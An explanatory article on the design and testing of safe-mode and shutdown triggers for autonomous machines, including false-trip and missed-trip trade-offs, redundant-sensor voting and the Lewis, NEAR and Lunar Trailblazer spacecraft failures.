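# Safe-mode and controlled-shutdown triggers for autonomous systems: design, simulated testing and failures

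## What a safe-mode trigger does and the two ways it can be wrong

A safe-mode trigger is a condition, computed from measurements, that makes an autonomous system leave normal operation. Depending on the design, the system may then enter a safe mode, which is a reduced way of operating that lasts until a person or a further check releases it. It may instead run a controlled shutdown, an ordered sequence that ends with the system stopped, or hand over to a human operator. Engineers build such triggers into spacecraft, aircraft, drones, robotaxis, insulin pumps and much ordinary factory equipment. The aim is to reach a safe state, meaning one whose risk is acceptable. A stopped machine is often in a safe state, but a drone that stops its motors fifty metres up is not.

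*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous workplaces, uses the word "autonomous" only for systems that make decisions without human intervention. This excludes a thermostat, which only reacts to a temperature. Most triggers are more like the thermostat than the machine they guard. The white paper recommends a similar arrangement for machine-learning components that are hard to analyse, in which a simpler "governor" checks their output before anything moves. A rule with one threshold is easy to inspect, but it can still be wrong in two ways. It can fire when nothing required it (a false trip), or it can fail to fire, or fire without effect, when there is a real hazard (a missed trip).

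### From measurement to reset

In this example, with invented figures, a driverless truck carries pallets around a warehouse. A laser scanner on its front measures the distance to the nearest object twenty times a second, and the control software compares each reading with a threshold of two metres. Because a single short reading could be a speck of dust, the software waits for three consecutive readings below the threshold, a requirement engineers call persistence. The trigger's action is then to apply the brakes. The truck stays still until a reset, which returns it to normal operation and includes any required checks.

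These choices depend on one another. At 1.5 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by one metre per second every second, the truck needs 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 metres to stop. Waiting for three readings takes up to 0.15 seconds, in which the truck covers another 23 centimetres. The two-metre threshold leaves about 65 centimetres to spare. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the braking distance doubles to 2.25 metres and the truck hits anyone standing in its path at the threshold, even though the scanner, the threshold and the software all worked as designed.

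*ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary from the American standards institute ANSI, describes the international standard for driverless industrial trucks. Under that standard, the brakes should be able to stop the truck within the range of its person detection, taking account of factors such as speed, friction, gradient and load. Other triggers in the standard need no scanner. The brakes act when the power supply fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering, and exceeding the rated speed also triggers a stop.

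The reset gets less attention than the threshold, but a badly designed reset can undo the protection the stop provided. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself after a stop if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. A truck that braked for a pedestrian may therefore start moving again once the aisle is clear. After an emergency stop, however, the stop command stays latched until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. The regulation exempts the travelling function of mobile machines from its section on stopping, but ISO 3691-4 still calls for an emergency stop on the truck.

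The regulation also limits the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine to stopping it, starting it, or moving it to a safe position. Even these actions must be available only if the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. In effect, this is a check on the reset, because the supervisor cannot restart the machine without a view of its surroundings. The regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. A 2026 amendment changes how it fits with the EU's AI Act, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a briefing on that amendment, describes the essential safety requirements as still fully applicable.

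### Cutting the power, and machines that have to keep going

Machine-safety engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 has three categories, which the robot maker Universal Robots describes in *Stop Categories*. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to an orderly halt under power, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to a halt and keeps the drives powered. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same scheme, as Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains.

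Category 0 is often not the safest choice. Schneider Electric describes it as an uncontrolled stop, because nothing regulates the braking once the power is gone. A truck with spring-applied brakes may lock its wheels while a tall pallet keeps moving, and an electromagnetic gripper drops its load. ISO 3691-4 therefore requires the load to stay within set limits during an emergency stop, and the European Union's regulation requires that a machine not drop anything it holds when the power fails. Category 1 avoids much of this by braking under power, but it relies on the control system for another second or two, which is risky if that system is what failed.

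Category 2 has the opposite weakness, because a motor that keeps its power lets the truck resume instantly but can also move it when it should not. The EU regulation therefore requires the machine to monitor and maintain the standstill. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for shutdown in the event of danger. It would suit a truck pausing to let another through a crossing, but not one stopping with a person under its forks. Schneider Electric notes that the choice of category depends on the risk assessment and the machine's functional requirements.

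All three categories are meant for machines that can safely stop. Engineers call a system fail-safe if stopping brings it to a safe state, and fail-operational if it must keep working after a fault, at least for a while. An aircraft in flight must be fail-operational. A driverless car at speed lies in between, because it can stop but needs working steering, brakes and sensors until it reaches a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state it brings itself to when it cannot continue. Even slow machinery can need some functions while it stops. Under the EU regulation, a power failure in the assisted steering must not prevent the driver from steering during that time. In a fail-operational design, the trigger often has to select which component to drop and which spare to bring in, and a mistake can disable the healthy component.

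### The exchange between false and missed trips

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) uses the process industry's term for a false trip, "spurious trip", which means that a safety function activates when there is no demand for it. A missed trip corresponds to what Ye calls a dangerous failure, in which the function does not activate when there is a real demand.

With one sensor of fixed quality, a designer can mostly only reduce one error by increasing the other. Suppose that each reading of the truck's scanner has a 0.01 probability of showing an obstacle that isn't there and a 0.05 probability of missing a real one. At twenty readings a second, a trigger that fires on a single obstacle reading would stop the truck for nothing about 720 times an hour. Requiring three obstacle readings in a row cuts the chance of a false trip to one in a million at each attempt, or about one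 every fourteen hours. But the chance that three given readings all detect a real obstacle is only 0.95³, or 0.857. If any of them misses it, the trigger fires a few readings late, with the truck closer to the obstacle. These figures also assume that readings are independent, but a cloud of dust that hangs in front of the scanner for two seconds spoils forty of them together.

Raising the distance threshold to four metres gives the truck ample room to brake, but also makes it stop for people who were never going to cross its path. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report of an expert seminar, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) warn that safety monitors might over-constrain the systems they guard. It is also not always clear which stops were false. Even a perfect sensor would not settle which action is acceptable in an ethically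 ambiguous condition, where the system's rules or estimates leave that question open.

### What extra channels buy

Several sensors can do better than one, and engineers combine them by voting. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains the usual notation. In "2oo3", or two out of three, the first number is how many devices must vote for a trip and the second is how many there are.

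Suppose each channel independently false-trips with probability 0.01 when nothing is wrong and misses with probability 0.05 when something is. If either of two channels can trigger safe mode, the system misses only when both do, with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, but the probability of a false trip rises to 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. If both must agree, the probability of a false trip falls to 0.01² = 0.0001, but the probability of a miss rises to 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If two of three must agree, the system errs only when at least two channels do, so the probability of a false trip is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, and the probability of a miss is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.0073. Of these rules, only two-of-three makes both errors less likely than a single channel does.

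The figures assume that the channels fail independently, but channels often don't. A common-cause failure is one event that misleads or disables several channels at once, and sometimes several machines. Rausand and Lundteigen's university lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the example of two pressure sensors that share a tap into the vessel. Solids plug the tap, so neither sensor detects the high pressure. The slides distinguish the root cause (the solids) from the coupling factor, the shared property that exposes both sensors to it. Our truck might carry two scanners of the same model, with the same software, mounted at the same height. Neither would detect a load that juts out above their beams.

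The standard measure of this is the beta factor (β), the fraction of a channel's failures that affect all the channels together. The table below repeats the voting example with β at 15 percent.

| Voting rule | False trip, independent | Missed trip, independent | False trip, 15% shared | Missed trip, 15% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Any one of two | 0.0199 | 0.0025 | 0.0184 | 0.0093 |
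| Both of two | 0.0001 | 0.0975 | 0.0016 | 0.0907 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0073 | 0.0017 | 0.0128 |

Shared failures weaken each rule most at the task it was designed for. Misses nearly quadruple under the any-one-of-two rule, which is meant to prevent them, and false trips become about sixteen times as common under the rule that both channels must agree, which is meant to prevent false trips. The consultancy exida makes the same observation. It also notes, as the table shows, that shared failures slightly reduce the chance of a miss when both channels must agree, because failures that coincide affect fewer occasions than failures that are spread out.

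In the example, shared misses alone have probability 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075, and adding more sensors of the same kind cannot bring the system's miss probability below that. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the common-cause term in the formulas is the same for one-of-two and two-of-three voting, because the model assumes that a common cause always disables every channel. This assumption is pessimistic when any one of three channels is enough to stop the truck, because an event that disables only two leaves the third working.

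The 15 percent comes from field data. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Among process transmitters (the instruments that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow), they counted 112 dangerous failures that automatic checks had not detected, and 32 of these belonged to common-cause events. They proposed a β of 15 percent for these transmitters, where an industry handbook had used 6, and 15 percent instead of 7 for gas detectors. The any-one-of-two rule in the example would miss with probability 0.0052 at 6 percent and 0.0093 at 15 percent, so reliability calculations that used the older values were probably too optimistic. However, the installations differed widely, and conditions on an oil platform differ from those in a warehouse, so the 15 percent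 cannot be assumed to hold for scanners. The data also concern missed trips, and Ye notes that β may differ for false ones, so the false-trip column is only an illustration.

The remedies are to separate the channels physically and to make them different, for example by pairing a laser scanner with a pressure-sensitive bumper. Rausand and Lundteigen mention industries that avoid such diversity because it complicates the system and makes maintenance mistakes more likely. For channels that rely on machine learning, Troubitsyna and colleagues call for further research on how to identify common-cause failures, and caution against claiming diversity without proof that the components are sufficiently dissimilar.

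### Why most stops can be false

Suppose a truck develops one real fault per 10,000 hours and its trigger produces one false trip per 1,000 hours. Over 10,000 hours, staff see eleven stops, ten of them false. The trigger is sound by ordinary standards, but real faults are so rare that even a low false-trip rate produces more false stops than real ones. Halving that rate would still leave five of every six stops false. If two-of-three voting cut false trips by the proportion the table gives for independent channels, there would be about three false stops for every ten real faults. With 15 percent of failures shared between channels, there would be about seventeen for every ten.

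Ye lists three consequences of frequent false trips. Production stops for no reason. People have to investigate and restart the process, and each restart is a chance for human error. Operators also lose trust in the function and bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Bypassing is the worst of these for safety because the trigger can't respond to a real hazard while it is off. If operators switch off an any-one-of-two trigger for one hour in ten, the chance of a miss rises from 0.0025 to about 0.10, forty times as high, and sensor quality then hardly affects the result. The European Union's regulation requires protective devices that are not easy to bypass, but a determined shift manager with a production target can usually still bypass them.

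IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly), requires designers to specify a maximum false-trip rate for each safety function. Ye reports that engineers often neglect this requirement because the probability of a missed trip determines a function's safety rating. Ye also reports that neither IEC 61511 nor the general standard, IEC 61508, gives a formula for the false-trip rate.

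### What each kind of test can show

Showing that a trigger rarely fails takes many tests. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 0.25 percent of real hazards, an engineer needs about 1,200 representative trials without a miss. To show at the same confidence level that it produces fewer than one false trip per 1,000 hours, the engineer needs about 3,000 hours of operation without a false trip. Few companies will run 1,200 physical trials with a loaded truck and a dummy, so much of the testing is done in simulation.

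In a pure software simulation, the truck, its scanner and the warehouse are all models. Trials cost almost nothing, and an engineer can repeat the same encounter with every combination of speed, load and floor friction. This works well for finding logic errors, such as a persistence counter that never clears, but much less well for estimating false trips. False trips come largely from dust, glare, reflective wrapping and worn connectors, and a simulated warehouse contains only the nuisances someone thought to include. Troubitsyna and colleagues name performance, repeatability and fidelity to the real world as persistent difficulties of simulation.

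A hardware-in-the-loop test replaces part of the model with real hardware. The truck's actual control computer receives artificial sensor signals and sends commands to simulated motors and brakes. This can reveal delays that a software model with ideal timing would not. For example, if the processor is busy and three readings take 0.3 seconds instead of 0.15, the truck travels an extra 23 centimetres before it brakes. The scanner and the brakes are still models, so this test cannot reveal a dirty lens or a slippery floor.

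Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose, in a simulation or on hardware, to see whether the trigger responds correctly. For example, an engineer might freeze a reading, cut a cable or delay a message. The EU regulation is a useful source of faults to inject because it covers the interruption, return and fluctuation of the power supply or network connection. In all these cases, the machine must not start unexpectedly, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once it has received a stop command. The return of power is easy to forget but worth testing. Fault injection can show how the system responds to a fault but not how often the fault will occur, and it tests only the faults on the engineer's list. Injecting faults one at a time also leaves common causes untested, so the engineer has to blind both scanners together to test those.

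Only a test of the finished machine, loaded and on the kind of floor where it will work, measures the real stopping distance. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the final draft of ISO 3691-4, has a separate clause on testing how trucks detect people and a mandatory annex on preparing the trucks' operating zones. Such tests are realistic but, according to the 2021 white paper, hard to make exhaustive. Their results also go out of date as brakes wear and lenses cloud. In Rausand and Lundteigen's formulas, the common-cause contribution to missed trips is βλτ/2, where λ is the rate of undetected failures and τ is the time between tests. A hidden failure goes undiscovered for half the interval on average, so testing twice as often halves this contribution.

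The *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* white paper recommends combining simulation and physical tests with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a model of the system. A proof can cover every case within its model, including those testers would not think of. Troubitsyna and colleagues add that such a proof holds only in context, so a proof about a model that assumes dry concrete applies only to dry concrete. The white paper also recommends continued monitoring after deployment to narrow what it calls the reality gap between design-time assumptions and run-time conditions.

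Each of these tests also needs a pass criterion. Troubitsyna and colleagues argue that it should account for the severity of failures as well as their number. Under the obvious criterion for a safe-mode trigger, that the machine stopped, a truck would pass even if it stopped across a fire exit or on someone's foot.

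## Spacecraft safe modes: Lewis, NEAR and Lunar Trailblazer

A driverless truck can brake and wait for someone to reach it, but a spacecraft in safe mode has to keep collecting power, hold its temperatures within limits and maintain a radio link. Its battery drains once its solar panels turn away from the Sun, its propellant can freeze, and its operators may be unable to reach it if its antenna points the wrong way. Most spacecraft therefore have to actively control which way they face while in safe mode.

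Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the usual safe mode at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many planetary missions. When triggered, the software switches off everything non-essential, cancels the command sequence in progress, turns the spacecraft to a thermally safe orientation and changes to a low-gain antenna, whose broad beam tolerates poor pointing. Protecting the hardware and staying in contact with Earth can conflict. JPL's guide to its own practice, *Fault Protection* (1995), puts the safety of the hardware first, the link from Earth second and the link back to Earth third. Operators can do nothing for a spacecraft that can't receive commands, but they may still be able to repair one that receives them without answering.

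A spacecraft has to do all this without help from the ground. Signals from the Cassini probe at Saturn took well over an hour to reach Earth, and Morgan notes that if a pressure valve there failed to close, the tank could reach a catastrophic pressure before the first warning arrived. A satellite in low Earth orbit may be in range of a ground station for only about five minutes at a time. Under the Jet Propulsion Laboratory guide, the safe state should last at least two weeks.

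The guide also requires that a false trip not endanger the spacecraft, but relaxes this to a goal during critical events such as entering orbit, when finishing the manoeuvre takes priority over safety. Morgan explains that engineers prevent a false alarm from triggering the same fault response forever by having the software disable the response after its last action. The one exception is the response to a long silence from Earth, which keeps trying different radios and antennas until a command arrives. Disabling responses is sensible, but somebody also has to check what state the spacecraft is in afterwards.

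These designs make two simplifying assumptions: that faults occur one at a time, with each response finished before the next fault begins, and that fault protection usually need not cover mistakes by designers or operators. Lewis, NEAR and Lunar Trailblazer all got into trouble through such mistakes, and on each spacecraft several things went wrong together.

These cases are not typical of safe-mode entries. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) describe a database of 240 entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, the earliest launched in 1989. A spacecraft can be lost only once, so at least 219 of those entries did not end a mission.

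### Lewis and the axis nobody measured

Lewis was a small Earth-observation satellite that TRW built for NASA under a programme meant to make spacecraft "faster, better, cheaper". It reached orbit on 23 August 1997, and its operators lost contact three days later. NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) traced the loss to the safe mode and the operators' trust in it.

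TRW's specification required the safe mode to use small thrusters to keep the solar panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours without ground intervention. It failed because of an instability in how rigid bodies spin. A rigid body can spin steadily about three perpendicular axes, which differ in moment of inertia, a measure of how hard it is to start the body turning. Spin about the axis with the largest or smallest moment is stable, meaning that a small wobble stays small, but spin about the intermediate axis is unstable, which is why a tennis racket tossed end over end tends to come down with its faces swapped.

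If a body has moments of inertia A < B < C and spins about its intermediate axis at a rate Ω, a small wobble at first grows in proportion to e^(λt), where λ = Ω√((B − A)(C − B)/(AC)). For moments in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4 (invented figures), λ is about 0.35Ω, so the wobble doubles about every 19 minutes at a spin rate of a tenth of a degree per second and about every two minutes at one degree per second.

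Lewis's safe mode pointed the spacecraft's intermediate axis at the Sun, which can work as long as the thrusters keep the spin about that axis close to zero. But the mode relied on a single two-axis gyroscope that could not sense rotation about the axis facing the Sun. The engineers believed they didn't need that measurement, presumably because the panels stay fully lit during a slow roll about that axis.

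On the morning of 25 August, after two orbits without contact, the operators found Lewis out of control, about 28 degrees off the Sun and with 43 percent of its battery capacity used. They commanded it into safe mode, which kept it steady for four hours while the battery recharged. The mission's only crew then went to rest, and Lewis was unattended for about 12 hours.

During those hours a small imbalance, perhaps between thrusters, started the spacecraft spinning about the unmeasured axis. The control software could not detect this spin, so it did not counter it. As the spin grew, some of the rotation shifted to the axis with the largest moment of inertia. The gyro measured rotation about that axis, and the thrusters fired more and more often to counter it.

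This set off another trigger. The processor would disable the thrusters if they fired about any axis for more than 225 milliseconds (less than 0.4 percent) of any 61.4-second period. The rule was meant to save fuel and prevent an accidental spin-up, which a stuck thruster could cause. It disabled the main thrusters, control passed to the backup processor, and the same rule then disabled the backup thrusters.

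A body's angular momentum keeps its direction unless an outside torque acts on it, and Lewis's angular momentum pointed roughly at the Sun. As the spin shifted from the intermediate axis to the axis with the largest moment of inertia, the spacecraft therefore turned by up to 90 degrees, which pointed the new axis roughly at the Sun and left the solar panels nearly edge-on to it. The battery drained quickly, partly because of how TRW had designed the power and heating systems to behave in safe mode.

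By the time the crew found the problem, the battery had lost about 72 percent of its charge and Lewis was turning about twice a minute. At the next pass, with 82 percent gone, they re-enabled the backup thrusters and sent commands for three one-second pulses to slow the spin. They had addressed two of the commands incorrectly, so only one took effect. No one received another signal from Lewis, and it burned up in the atmosphere on 28 September.

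The cut-off rule responded to real excessive firing, so it was not quite a false trip. Its weakness was that disabling the thrusters would protect the spacecraft only if it then stayed more or less as it was. TRW had also used the 72-hour safe mode as a reason to staff the control room with one crew, even in the first month, and so relied on an unproven safeguard instead of people who might have noticed it failing.

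### A long simulation without the disturbance

TRW had tested this safe mode in simulation. The design drew on an earlier TRW satellite line called TOMS, so the engineers adapted the TOMS simulation to Lewis and ran it for about twice the 72 hours the specification required. The simulated spacecraft stayed stable throughout.

The simulation included neither a thruster imbalance nor any initial spin about the axis facing the Sun. The NASA board found that the TOMS engineers had studied the imbalance with a separate tool, so it was never part of the simulation that Lewis inherited. In a model with no disturbance, a body balanced on its unstable axis stays balanced indefinitely, so another thousand hours of simulation would have given the same result.

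The simulation also assumed that Lewis was in its planned orbit at 523 kilometres, when it was still in its initial orbit at 300 kilometres, where atmospheric drag is stronger. TRW then ran a hardware-in-the-loop test that used the same wrong orbit, again left out the imbalance, and lasted only 100 minutes, little more than one orbit.

After the loss, engineers reran the simulation with a thruster imbalance. The simulated Lewis spun up about its intermediate axis and went out of control, much as the real one had. Engineers on a concurrent commercial programme with a very similar control system had already found this instability by analysis and given their safe mode more than one gyro. The board thought a competent outside review would probably have caught the flaw.

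The TOMS-EP satellite entered safe mode for the seventh time on 13 December 1998, after a computed position jumped by thousands of kilometres, probably because radiation had corrupted a value in memory. The previous six entries had gone well. Robertson, Sabelhaus and colleagues explain in *The Recovery of TOMS-EP* that safe mode switched off the satellite's spinning wheels, waited at least ten minutes for friction to stop them, and then used thrusters to set the whole satellite turning gently. But in under two years of flight, drag in the wheel bearings had fallen by more than 60 percent, compared with less than 25 percent in a three-year ground test, so after ten minutes the wheels still held between a quarter and a third of their momentum. The satellite wobbled as it spun up, the software never reached its low-fuel mode, and the thrusters burned virtually all the remaining fuel in about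 six hours.

TOMS-EP survived. It ended up spinning faster than Lewis, but about an axis that faced the Sun, so its panels kept generating power. Engineers had two weeks to work out how to slow it with magnetic rods that push against the Earth's field, and it was operating again by the start of 1999. The Lewis board wrote that TOMS measured rotation about all three axes, but Robertson and colleagues describe a two-axis gyro in TOMS-EP's safe mode too. If they are right, the choice of which axis to point at the Sun may have mattered more to Lewis's fate than the lack of a third-axis measurement.

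### NEAR's aborted burn

A week after TOMS-EP's trouble, the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) spacecraft was due to fire its main engine for 15 minutes to catch up with the asteroid Eros. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) reconstructs what happened. It was written for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which ran the mission.

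During a burn, accelerometers measured sideways acceleration, because an engine that pushes off-centre can throw a spacecraft out of control. The software averaged four consecutive readings, taken at 100 a second, and aborted the burn if the average exceeded 0.10 m/s². Each average covered only 0.04 seconds, so even a brief jolt could end the burn. When the engine lit on 20 December 1998, the jolt probably exceeded 0.15 m/s², and the burn ended within a fraction of a second.

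This was a false trip. The engine sat in a separate module that projected from the base of the spacecraft, and the structure flexed at ignition, as expected. The accelerometers had recorded a similar jolt at the engine's only previous firing, in July 1997, but the team did not appreciate what it meant, or that the same force would accelerate the spacecraft more as its tanks emptied. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during start-up, or at least used heavier filtering or a higher threshold. These changes would probably have caused few missed trips, since an engine that really was pushing sideways would still be doing so a second later.

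The abort alone need not have done much harm, because the team had loaded a second attempt for the following day. NEAR tumbled because a command was missing from the script that ran after the abort. The spacecraft normally controlled its attitude with reaction wheels, flywheels that turn it one way by speeding up in the other. It had switched to thrusters for the burn, and the script should have switched it back, as the version used in July 1997 did. Since then the operators had adopted a new scripting tool and copied some old scripts into it by hand, but the investigators could not establish when or why the command disappeared.

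The abort put NEAR into the higher of its safe modes, which called for a turn of 19 degrees. The thrusters were still in control and pushed hard, turning the spacecraft at about one degree per second. After 24 seconds the script cut power to the thrusters, as intended, and the wheels took over by default, but they could not stop the turn in time. The radio signal vanished 37 seconds after the abort, and NEAR kept turning past the direction of the Sun. After the solar panels had not faced the Sun for 300 seconds, another rule moved the spacecraft down to its lowest safe mode, which pointed the panels at the Sun and rotated the spacecraft slowly about the line to the Sun.

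By now the spacecraft had too much angular momentum. To remove it, the thrusters fire in a momentum dump after a 30-minute warm-up. The warm-up took 37 minutes because the software misreported a wheel at its maximum speed as stationary and restarted the timer. NEAR probably settled facing the Sun in the meantime, but it drifted off again during the dump. For a few seconds after the dump, the thrusters still had power and, because of the missing command, still controlled attitude. They fired to turn the spacecraft back, and this firing triggered a second dump.

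Nobody on Earth could have intervened in time, because a signal took 20 minutes and 42 seconds each way. Even a command sent the instant the abort appeared on a screen would have arrived 41 minutes after the abort, near the end of the first dump.

The second dump triggered another protection. This rule switched the spacecraft to its backup attitude computer if the thrusters were in use for 300 seconds, so software limited each dump to 270 seconds. Start-up delays used up the 30-second margin, and the rule took effect. The switch removed the original error, because the backup computer started with default settings, including control by reaction wheels, but the dumps continued. After five switches between the two computers, the rule reached its built-in limit, and from then on nothing capped the length of a dump. Eight more dumps followed over the next seven hours, the longest lasting over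 1,000 seconds, and most of the wasted fuel was probably used during that period.

Ground antennas found NEAR again 27 hours after its signal vanished. It was facing the Sun in its lowest safe mode, rotating once every three hours, with a fully charged battery. It had carried out 15 dumps and lost about 29 of the 165 kilograms of fuel it had at the start. Hoffman and colleagues credit the fault protection with preventing a complete discharge of the battery, but say it may have prolonged the tumbling. NEAR photographed Eros as it flew past on 23 December. On 3 January 1999, a 24-minute burn put it on course to meet the asteroid on 14 February 2000, 13 months late, with enough fuel for the original mission but almost none to spare.

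### More than 128 attempts to repeat the flight

Neither of the NEAR team's two simulators had revealed the missing command. One ran entirely in software and left out the rules that respond to faults. The other, called the brassboard, ran the actual flight code on replicas of all six flight processors. Before the burn, operators ran the burn commands on the brassboard, but they simulated only a successful burn. When investigators later simulated an abort, every run showed the damage the script did.

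The brassboard was hard to set up, and it often produced strange results that long analysis traced to the brassboard itself. Operators often ignored such results and avoided running extra cases, much as people stop using a trigger that raises too many false alarms. Engineers had tested burn aborts before launch, but with earlier versions of the flight software.

Investigators ran more than 128 brassboard simulations, improving the models as they went. The simulations matched the flight reasonably well for about the first 47 minutes. After that, the simulated NEAR recovered quickly unless the investigators added a further fault.

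The investigators' best clue was that NEAR's operators had found the gyros in a coarse backup mode, which normally begins when a spacecraft turns faster than about 11 degrees per second. No simulation came near that rate without an added fault. When the investigators forced the simulated gyros into this mode and made their output seven to ten times noisier than anything measured in flight, the simulated NEAR kept dumping momentum as the real one had. But the simulated spacecraft continued until the noise was reduced, while the real one twice stopped for over an hour, resumed, and finally settled by itself. The investigators could think of no mechanism that would make the noise rise and fall in this way.

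They also suspected propellant sloshing in the half-full tanks, but the industry's standard slosh model became numerically unstable in some high-rate runs. A review of the flight software found 17 errors. Some could have prolonged the recovery, but they did not fully account for it. Hoffman and colleagues published their report without a complete explanation.

The NEAR failure reveals a more serious limit of simulation than the Lewis failure does. Engineers could have exposed the Lewis flaw by adding one disturbance to their simulation that the TOMS team already knew about. The NEAR investigators knew the outcome and had the real code and months to work with, yet they still could not find what their model lacked. Their simulator reproduced the first 47 minutes of the failure, but this gave little assurance that it could accurately model the next seven hours.

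Although part of the failure remains unexplained, a single simulated abort would have exposed the script error. Without that error, the investigators think, NEAR would probably have recovered in time to use a backup burn and enter orbit in January 1999 as planned. They recommend simulating failed manoeuvres as well as successful ones, with the highest fidelity for the subsystems that take part in safe mode. They also call NEAR's safe modes overly complex, with control passing among several computers along too many paths. After launch, the project returned $3.6 million in unspent funds to NASA, some of which the investigators suggest could have paid for a better simulator.

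### Lunar Trailblazer's colliding responses

Lunar Trailblazer was a small probe that Lockheed Martin built to map water on the Moon. It launched on 26 February 2025 and made contact within the hour, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA's Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends* (2025). Operators lost it the next day. NASA's review of the failure became public a year later through a freedom-of-information request, according to NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026), which gives the mission's cost as $72 million. *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (Melito, 2025) describes the chain of faults.

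It began with a trigger meant to protect the power system from excessive voltage. Its threshold was too low, and it fired four times without an overvoltage. A power specialist had worked out and documented the correct value before launch, but nobody carried it over into the final fault-protection documents or the flight software.

These false trips were serious because they caused resets that put the spacecraft into a faulty safe mode. The safe mode's commands for pointing the solar arrays contained a value with the wrong sign, which turned the arrays away from the Sun. Operators discovered this and corrected the arrays by command, but they did not update the copy in permanent memory, so each later reset restored the wrong value and turned the arrays away again.

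The two responses also interfered with each other. Safe mode and the overvoltage response each ran as a stored sequence of commands, and each could move the arrays. The overvoltage response should have cancelled the safe-mode sequence, but it relied on an abort command that did not work with the flight software. Both sequences kept running, their array commands conflicted, and the main computer rebooted. Melito criticises the design for having two parallel authorities over safe mode, and notes that Lockheed Martin had not examined what would happen if its fault sequences ran at the same time.

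The connection between the computer and an off-the-shelf power unit also caused resets. Engineers had seen such errors and resets in ground testing but hadn't found the cause. They ran out of time to change the unit, so they wrote fault responses to handle the symptoms. In flight, those responses caused spontaneous power resets, and the fault management eventually reached its reboot limit, which the review lists among the root causes and calls a dead end. The same sort of built-in limit had left Lewis without thrusters and NEAR without a cap on its dumps.

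A reset then left the radio in a configuration that accepted no commands, although operators could detect its carrier signal for about four hours. They had prepared commands to turn the arrays to the Sun and files to correct both the safe-mode value and the voltage threshold. The radio's settings were right the third time it came up, but within five minutes the battery was too low to run it.

The recovery responses had restored the radio, but too late for anyone to use it. Melito judges that any one of the faults might have been recoverable with enough time. Time was short partly because the operations team was thinly staffed. It had no formal anomaly-response group and no clear person in charge of handling anomalies, and its on-call specialists were absent when the signal disappeared at about 4:30 a.m. California time. A specialist checking the battery's charge during the night would have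 seen serious cause for alarm.

*Lunar Trailblazer Spacecraft Tracking and Mission Recovery Attempt* (Ehlmann, Bellerose and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team then used telescopes and radar to work out the probe's spin and predict when its solar arrays might catch enough sunlight to restart it. Ground stations listened almost continuously, but the probe drifted out of useful radio range, and the attempt ended on 6 July 2025.

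### The array test nobody ran to the end

The sign error would have been among the easiest of these faults to find. Before launch, Lockheed Martin commanded each solar array's motor to a positive angle and watched it turn clockwise, as the interface document specified. But the flight commands defined each motor's axis as pointing out of the spacecraft instead of into it. A turn that looks clockwise from one end of an axis looks counter-clockwise from the other, so a positive angle in the flight commands meant the opposite motion. An array that needs to turn 90 degrees to face the Sun but turns 90 degrees the other way ends up facing directly away from it. NPR reports that the arrays did point 180 degrees from the Sun.

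The motors matched their document and the commands matched their definition, so a check of either alone would have passed. During testing, someone recorded that the two arrays rotated in opposite directions, but the team closed the item with a note that the flight software's commands accounted for this.

An end-to-end test would have run the final safe-mode commands through the final flight software, and someone would then have checked which way the solar panels faced. The project had listed such a test as one it could not drop. But Lockheed Martin tested without the final software and operating commands, and the project overlooked this exception to its own rule. Because the launch trajectory arrived late, the company loaded a new safe-mode configuration shortly before shipping and ran a shortened check. By then, the spacecraft was in a configuration that prevented the panels from moving.

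Lockheed Martin said in a statement to NPR that it was improving its fault management, flight software and testing while "balancing risk acceptance" on cheaper, faster programmes. Scott Hubbard, a former director of NASA's Ames Research Center, told NPR that accepting more risk on such missions should mean risking less precise science, not the whole spacecraft. The missing array test supports Hubbard's view. Melito notes that it never appeared on the project's list of risks, so nobody had weighed the consequences of skipping it or decided that the mission could do without it.

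NASA gave extra scrutiny to Escapade, another low-cost mission, before it left for Mars in November 2025. The same wrong axis definition turned up in Janus, a cancelled Lockheed Martin spacecraft now in storage. Melito advises correcting the definition and running the full array test if it is ever taken out.

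## Automatic ground collision avoidance in aircraft

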